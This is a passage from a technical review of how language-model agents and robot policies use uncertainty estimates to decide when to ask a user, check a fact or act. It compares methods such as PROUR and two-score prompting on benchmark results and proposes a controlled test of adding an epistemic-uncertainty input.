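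PROUR also raised the success rates of stronger agents, from 25.19% to 40.25% for Qwen3-32B and from 37.12% to 48.20% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These tests had no prompted router, so they show that stronger agents benefit from asking and checking, but not whether they need two estimates to do it.

On τ³-bench, a later benchmark that adds telecom customers, PROUR completed an average of 29.00% of tasks without retraining or new thresholds. The average was 26.33% for the prompted router and 27.23% for VerifiAgent, the best earlier method, which only checks facts. The prompted router did better on the airline tasks, completing 36% compared with PROUR's 30%.

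### The cost of sampling

PROUR makes 30 model calls before each decision: 5 to propose interpretations, 20 to propose actions and 5 to score them. A task took 697 seconds on average. When Li and colleagues limited the agent to 16 decisions per task, the average time fell to 559 seconds and the success rate rose slightly to 29.42%. They suggest that further questions and checks mostly produce redundant information once the agent has resolved the main uncertainties.

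The thresholds also depend on the model. With GLM-4-32B as both the agent and the source of the estimates, the thresholds tuned for Qwen3-8B gave a success rate of 33.26%. New thresholds of 0.20 for disagreement and 0.08 for remaining entropy raised it to 37.00%. A developer who switches models therefore needs new labelled decisions or has to accept worse results.

### Asking the model for two numbers

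The agent can instead write down both numbers itself, which takes much less compute. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instructs the agent to rate its request uncertainty before each action, and then its confidence in the action. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. The whole process takes one model call per step.

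Matsnev created two tests by removing details from half the tasks in existing benchmarks. In WebShop-Clarification, an online shopping task, the request might omit a colour or material. In ALFWorld-Clarification, which simulates household chores in text, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". When the agent asks about an incomplete task, it receives the original request.

The comparison used five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. In one baseline, the agent was asked for a single confidence score at each step. In another, it could also see its earlier scores. In both, the agent could ask for clarification and was instructed to do so if the goal was ambiguous. The table averages the five models' results.

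| Test | Measure | One score | One score with memory | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld-Clarification | F1 score for asking | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ALFWorld-Clarification | Tasks completed | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |
| WebShop-Clarification | F1 score for asking | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| WebShop-Clarification | Tasks completed | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |

On ALFWorld-Clarification, the agent with two uncertainty scores had an F1 73% higher than the agent with a single confidence score. An agent that asked about every task would catch every incomplete request and be right half the time, for an F1 of about 0.67. The two-score agent barely beat that on ALFWorld-Clarification and did considerably worse on WebShop-Clarification. F1 favors an agent that always asks. Measured by accuracy, the two-score agent was right on about 68% of ALFWorld-Clarification tasks and about 49% of WebShop-Clarification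 tasks, where the second figure is no better than random guessing.

The baselines weren't entirely fair either. Only the two-score agent had a rule linking a score to the decision to ask, and detailed advice on recognising a missing preference. Matsnev didn't test an agent that had to ask whenever its single confidence score was low. The two-score agent's decision to ask also depends on request uncertainty alone, so much of the gain may come from choosing a more suitable single score for that decision.

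Better questions didn't clearly lead to more completed tasks, even though asking carried no penalty and the answers supplied all the missing information. The average success rate on ALFWorld-Clarification fell because of DeepSeek, which asked about nearly every incomplete task but also about many complete ones. Its success rate fell from 54.0% to 22.9%, while the average for the other four models rose from 38.0% to 40.9%.

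Across all five benchmarks, including three whose tasks had no missing details, the average success rate was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% when the agent could also see its earlier scores, and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev calls this decline capability dilution. In runs where only the two-score agent failed, it had often written at length about whether the request was complete and then little about which action to take. With about 2,500 runs per method, differences this small could be due to chance. The loss was larger on REAL, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, where success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

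The second number also did not clearly improve fault detection, which means predicting from an agent's scores whether it will fail. Some of the high results on this test arose only because failed runs tend to be longer. The agent remained overconfident under every method. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to separate the sources of uncertainty instead of asking for more numbers in the prompt, and cites a 3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy at clarification rose from 36.5% to 65.2% with such training.

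### Are two categories enough?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty no longer suits agents. In their example, a user asks, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. If the agent has to answer immediately, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the question doesn't specify which date the user wants. If the agent can ask, the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user then doesn't know or doesn't care, it becomes aleatoric again. The label depends on what the agent plans to do next, so the agent can't use it to make that plan.

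Kirchhof and colleagues propose treating underspecification as a separate kind of uncertainty. The user may have left out a detail, such as the country, or not made the task clear. More training can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the request and not from gaps in the model's knowledge. They cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found that 56% of the test questions in one collection of Google searches were ambiguous in this way.

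Kirchhof and colleagues also want agents to explain their doubts in words. An agent could list the likely answers, explain why it can't choose between them and say what information would help, instead of reporting 50% confidence. For the film question, it could give the release dates for several countries, which may be less trouble for the user than answering a question. But they accept that numbers are better when the recipient is another automated system, since a program can compare a number with a threshold more easily than it can interpret an explanation. Many policies that choose between asking, checking and acting are programs like this.

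*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a new framework, partly because an agent's uncertainty involves users and tools as well as the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* goes further by listing five sources of uncertainty, each with its own responses.

| Source | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | A request with several valid readings | Ask the user |
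| Epistemic | A required fact the model doesn't know | Look it up or hand over the case |
| Tools and environment | Contradictory search results | Repeat the search or check another source |
| Accumulated error | A misread document early in the task | Go back or make a new plan |
| Other agents | Several agents repeating one mistake | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how uncertainty is lost when one part of a system passes its work to another. An agent might be almost evenly split between two search terms, but the search tool receives only the one the agent chose. Later parts of the system then treat the results as reliable. Attaching a confidence score would show that the choice was risky, but not why, or whether the system should search again, ask the user or change its plan. Shi and colleagues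 suggest passing on part of the model's internal activity instead.

In Shi and colleagues' experiment with a small model answering factual questions, the model's internal activity predicted its uncertainty better than either a single score or a written explanation did. But the uncertainty labels in the test were based on one quantity, semantic entropy. The main argument against a single score is that internal activity helps a system choose the right response, though the experiment doesn't show this. The researchers acknowledge that a score is still useful when the risk is simple and local.

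The reply to all these proposals is that a policy needs only as many categories as it has different responses. An agent that can ask, look up or act needs to estimate how much asking and looking up would each help. If it can also make a new plan, it needs a third estimate. It doesn't need to know whether the doubt is "really" aleatoric or epistemic. Li and colleagues take this view of PROUR, describing its two terms as practical labels for where the missing information is.

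This works only if the labels match who can supply the information, and even PROUR's labels don't always do so. The guide Li and colleagues used to label decisions puts a missing email address or order number in the category for checking, because it is a fact rather than a preference. But if the customer hasn't given a name or an email address, the agent may be unable to find them in the database and have to ask.

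Labeling the uncertainty also doesn't determine what the agent should do first. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two later flights the customer prefers, and there is an even chance that only one has seats, in which case the customer would take it. Asking first costs 0.10, plus at least 0.02 to check for seats, for a total of at least 0.12. Checking both flights first costs 0.04, and the agent then has to ask only half the time, so the expected total is 0.09. PROUR would probably ask first, because the two interpretations lead to searches for different dates.

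The value of asking can also change during a task while the risk of failure stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 40% risk of failure just before it cancels a customer's non-refundable ticket, and asking a question would reduce this to 5%. After the cancellation the risk might still be 40%, but a question would reduce it only to 38%. If asking has a loss of 0.05 and failure has a loss of 1, the agent should ask before cancelling but not afterwards. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the general point that a threshold on risk is the best rule only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk. Splitting the risk by source doesn't remove this problem, since the customer's wishes may be equally unclear before and after the cancellation.

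## Giving uncertainty estimates to a learned policy as inputs

Many of the policies described so far follow hand-written rules, such as asking the user when an uncertainty estimate exceeds 0.25. A developer can instead add uncertainty estimates to a policy's other inputs, such as a camera image or a conversation, and let training determine how the policy uses them. The developer then doesn't have to set thresholds or decide in advance what the policy should do when epistemic uncertainty is high.

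Researchers have given learned policies uncertainty estimates as inputs in work on robots, medical tests and language models, but usually only one kind of estimate. No published experiment appears to compare all four relevant policies: one with no uncertainty input, one with a confidence score, one with total uncertainty, and one with separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

### When an extra input can help

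An extra input can improve the best possible policy only if it carries information about the best action that the other inputs lack. Suppose a robot arm must decide whether to grasp a mug or stop, and stopping has a loss of 0.30. In a second version of the task, the robot can also call an operator who knows the true process, so the expected loss from calling is the aleatoric part plus 0.10.

| Mug | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part | Best action without an operator | Best action with an operator |
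|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and dry | 0.10 | 0.02 | Grasp | Grasp |
| Familiar and wet | 0.42 | 0.02 | Stop | Stop |
| Unfamiliar and dry | 0.42 | 0.32 | Stop | Call |

Without an operator, the best action depends only on total uncertainty, so the epistemic estimate is redundant. With an operator, the wet mug and the unfamiliar mug need different actions even though their total uncertainty is the same. If the two mugs are equally common, a policy given only the total can do no better than stop for both, with an average loss of 0.30. Adding the epistemic estimate as an input lowers the average loss to 0.25.

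The epistemic estimate may still be redundant if the robot's camera shows whether a mug is wet. An estimate that a fixed model calculates from an image can't contain information that the image lacks. But it can help a policy that sees the image, because the policy doesn't have to learn the calculation from its own limited experience. The model may also have learned from data that the policy never saw.

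An uncertainty input must also mean the same thing after training as it did during training. Suppose the developer switches to a larger model that halves the epistemic estimates. The epistemic estimate for the unfamiliar mug falls to 0.16 and the total to 0.26. A policy that has learned to grasp when the total is below 0.30 will now grasp this mug, although the true expected loss is still 0.42.

### Experiments with uncertainty inputs

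*Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2019) trains a simulated robot to reach a goal without collisions. One network predicts the robot's next laser scan, with a variance for each point. The policy receives the current scan, the predicted scan and the variances, which estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

The experiment simulated a failing sensor by narrowing its field of view from 180 degrees to between 150 and 60, and ran each test 50 times with 20 robots. In every test, the policy reached its goal more often and collided less often than a baseline that ignored uncertainty, and the gap widened as the view narrowed. At 60 degrees, the policy also got stuck more often because it was more cautious. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the input, because the variances also controlled how much the policy's actions varied at random. It also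 didn't include a version with an epistemic estimate.

*Active Feature Acquisition with Generative Surrogate Models* (Li and Oliva, 2020) studies policies that choose which measurement to take next, such as a medical test or one pixel of a hidden image, and when to stop and make a prediction. A separate model gives the policy its current prediction, estimates of the missing measurements with their uncertainty, and the expected information gain from taking each missing measurement, which is the mutual information between that measurement and the quantity to predict.

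Accuracy fell when Li and Oliva removed all these inputs in a test on handwritten digits. The separate model calculates the inputs from measurements the policy already has, so here redundant information made learning easier. The ablation doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the uncertainty estimates, because it also removed the predictions and guesses. At every budget in another test, the learned policy beat a greedy rule that always takes the measurement with the highest expected gain. This supports having the policy learn how to use an estimate.

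A policy can also receive more detailed input than an uncertainty score. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) gives the policy a list of weights, one for each member of an ensemble that predicts future rewards. The weights change as the agent acts and sees which members predict well. They indicate which members are more reliable, while an epistemic estimate would show only how much the members disagree.

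The closest controlled comparison of epistemic and aleatoric estimates uses them as penalties instead of inputs. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) describes agents that learn from recorded data to jointly control a simulated walking robot. Subtracting an epistemic penalty from their rewards worked significantly better than subtracting an aleatoric one in every setting but one. However, the environment had no randomness, so the aleatoric penalty had no real noise to measure, and the comparison left out total uncertainty.

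### Keeping doubts in a language model's memory

A language-model agent reads a text record of its earlier steps, so developers can give it an uncertainty input by keeping its stated confidence in that record. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) have an agent write a confidence score and an explanation with each action, and keep both in the record. On ALFWorld's household tasks, this reduced the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.306 to 0.109, though better calibration does not guarantee better actions.

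Matsnev's comparison of prompts, described earlier, works as a rough ablation of this idea. The average success rates for the three prompts were close, but those for GPT-5.1 varied much more:

| Benchmark | Confidence not kept | Confidence kept | Confidence and request uncertainty kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 31.9% | 41.8% | 26.1% |
| ALFWorld | 57.5% | 68.5% | 58.9% |
| REAL | 32.1% | 30.4% | 19.2% |

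Each percentage comes from a single run of about 100 tasks, so even a ten-point difference could be due to chance. All three prompts also required a confidence score, so the experiment can't show how the agent would have done without one.

The largest effect came from keeping alternative explanations in the agent's memory. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an online service that times out. An agent that records only "the service failed" may never try it again, and so never find out that it was temporarily limiting requests. Their system stores both explanations, each with a probability p. New evidence of strength d in favour of an explanation raises its probability to

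1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

up to a limit of 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.4 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.7. When the researchers reduced each set of explanations to one conclusion, success on ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 28.7%. This ablation removed the alternatives as well as their probabilities, so a plain list of possible explanations might have kept much of the benefit.

### Step number and run length as baselines

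An uncertainty input should also be more useful than information the policy can easily get without it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* compares agents' stated chances of success with a simple model that uses only the step number. The step number can be informative because successful runs often finish early, while failing ones continue until they reach the step limit.

The study measures calibration with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). Researchers record the agent's stated chance of success at every step, group similar values, and compare each group's average with how often those runs eventually succeeded. TC-ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of steps in each group. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.8 chance of success at 60 of 100 steps and a 0.4 chance at the other 40. If the eventual success rate is 0.6 for the first group and 0.5 for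 the second, TC-ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

The table also shows how well each signal ranks steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles.

| Task and model | Ranking by stated confidence | Ranking by step number | TC-ECE of stated confidence | TC-ECE of step number |
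|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The step number did much better on ALFWorld, while the differences on HotpotQA could be due to chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same HotpotQA questions, confidence ranked runs better than the step number, which scored only 0.495. But the more capable model was worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

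The calibration comparison gives the step number an advantage, because the simple model learned from the outcomes of other runs while the agents' confidence was not adjusted. After recalibration on ALFWorld, the confidence had a TC-ECE about as low as the step number's, but its ranking scores were still only 0.549 and 0.498.

Ranking runs by the Llama agent's confidence was worse than guessing, so a rule that intervened when confidence was low would usually pick the wrong runs. A learned policy could reverse the signal and get a ranking score of 0.707, but that is still below the 0.768 from ranking by step number. The reversed signal might also stop working after a model update.

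Matsnev found a similar problem when predicting failure from complete runs. With GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, the product of all the confidence scores in a run scored 0.90 to 0.96 at separating successes from failures, depending on the prompt. One divided by the number of steps scored 0.96 to 0.99, and replacing the confidence scores with random numbers still gave 0.92 to 0.94. A product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step, so it can separate runs mainly by their length. On WebShop, the real confidence scores did slightly better than run length.

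A policy can't use the total length of a run as an input, because that length isn't available until the run ends. It can use the current step number, so the step number is the fairer baseline for an uncertainty input.

### Epistemic scores from a finished robot policy

An ensemble is an expensive source of inputs for a robot. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compute epistemic scores from a single finished policy that turns images, a written instruction and the robot's position into movements. They compare the policy's internal features for a new situation with its features for the training demonstrations:

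u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here z stands for the new features and Z for the demonstrations' features. The function k measures similarity, which falls from 1 towards 0 as distance increases. K contains the similarities among the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With one demonstration and λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 for a situation identical to the demonstration, 0.75 for one with a similarity of 0.5, and almost 1 for one that has nothing in common with it.

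Keller and colleagues used two versions of the score to decide which starting situations to hand to a stronger policy. They tested them on ten simulated household tasks, with three training runs. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1, the two versions scored 0.50 and 0.51, disagreement between two policies scored 0.48, and the entropy of one policy's actions scored 0.29. This entropy is a fair single-score baseline because it comes from the same policy.

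However, a count of each task's training demonstrations scored 0.52, so the epistemic scores were mostly identifying tasks with few or no demonstrations. A count can't rank situations within a task, but the best epistemic score reached only 0.11 there. A count is also unavailable for a new task, so the epistemic scores could still be useful after deployment.

The scores were also useful for choosing new demonstrations. After 75 requests, the lower-compute version gave a success rate of 65.7%, compared with 61.9% for two-policy disagreement and 54.7% for random choice. It added about 15 minutes of GPU time over the whole experiment, while two-policy disagreement added about 15 hours.

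In a separate test, Keller and colleagues computed separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's position. Blacking out the wrist camera raised only that camera's score. Giving an instruction for a different task, whose objects were absent from the scene, raised none of the scores, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. Scores based on features that combined the inputs detected the mismatch. A policy that received both kinds of score might learn when to check a camera and when to ask for a new instruction, but nobody has tested this.

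Unfamiliar situations aren't always harmful. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score with no observed drop in success. When something hid the target object from the main camera, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the original, so handing control to it would have been a mistake. A policy that receives the score as an input could learn which unfamiliar situations matter, provided its training includes them.

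A single score can also be enough to detect a change. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) tests a robot policy on objects moved further and further from their usual positions. The uncertainty score rose with each change, while the success rate fell from 99.6% to 54.7%, 34.0% and 10.2%. In such cases, a second estimate would be useful only if it helped the policy choose a response, because the first already detects the change.

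### How an uncertainty input can fail

The scale of an input can drift even within one run. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent's stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. These errors partly cancelled in the agent's TC-ECE of 0.125. Recalibrating all the steps together lowered the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged. A policy that receives the step number along with the confidence can learn to correct for this drift.

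To test a sudden change in scale, Fan and colleagues doubled the uncertainty values that their trained policy received. The robot hesitated repeatedly at the entrance to a narrow corridor and never went in.

A policy can also learn its estimator's errors. For example, Keller and colleagues' score is close to zero for every situation in the demonstrations used to calculate it. A policy trained on those situations would almost never receive a high value, so it couldn't learn how to respond to one. Developers can avoid this by calculating each demonstration's score from the other demonstrations.

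Another problem is that the policy affects which data it collects. The agent that stops using an online service never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's actions change how often it meets each situation, which can invalidate some models of its sensor errors. It recommends estimating the chance of each sensor reading separately for each true situation, since those chances don't depend on how often the agent meets that situation. The method for adaptive offline policies avoids part of the problem by training on randomly drawn ensemble weights, so the policy also learns to act on beliefs that would rarely arise.

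Estimates also take computation at every step. Li and Oliva had to calculate the expected gain from every remaining measurement each time, so they used an approximation that was much faster and worked about as well. For language models, writing out more scores can cause the capability dilution described earlier.

### A fair test of the second input

A fair test would train several versions of a policy on the same task, all with the same ordinary observations and the step number.

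| Version | Uncertainty inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | None | Shows whether any uncertainty input helps |
| Confidence | Recalibrated top-class probability | Tests the simplest single score |
| Total | Recalibrated total uncertainty | Tests the single score closest to the split |
| Both | Total and epistemic uncertainty | Tests the second estimate |
| Shuffled | Total uncertainty and another case's epistemic estimate | Checks whether the estimate's content matters |

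All the estimates should come from the same model. Another version should have no uncertainty input and use the same extra computation for a larger policy. The researchers should recalibrate the single scores on separate data, because Peale and colleagues found that calibration alone can provide much of the gain that appears to come from separating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

The shuffled version would swap epistemic estimates between cases with similar total uncertainty and step numbers, during both training and testing. The policy would receive the same number of inputs with a similar range of values, but the epistemic estimate would describe a different case. If this version did as well as the one with the correct estimates, the improvement would have come from something other than knowing the epistemic uncertainty.

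If the success rate is near 50%, the test would need about 9,800 independent runs per version to detect a two-point difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, and about 390 to detect a ten-point difference. Giving every version the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but the researchers would also have to train each version several times, because results can vary between training runs.

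Evaluations should report results separately for small datasets, large datasets with noisy outcomes, rare subgroups and unfamiliar conditions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in an agent's starting position, in how its environment behaves, in its rewards and in what it observes. *RobustRLlib* (2026) points out that a policy may cope with one kind of change and fail under another. A single average could therefore hide where the second uncertainty estimate helps.

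Theory predicts that giving a policy both estimates helps most in rare subgroups. If it helps only there, developers whose systems rarely handle such cases can leave out the second estimate.
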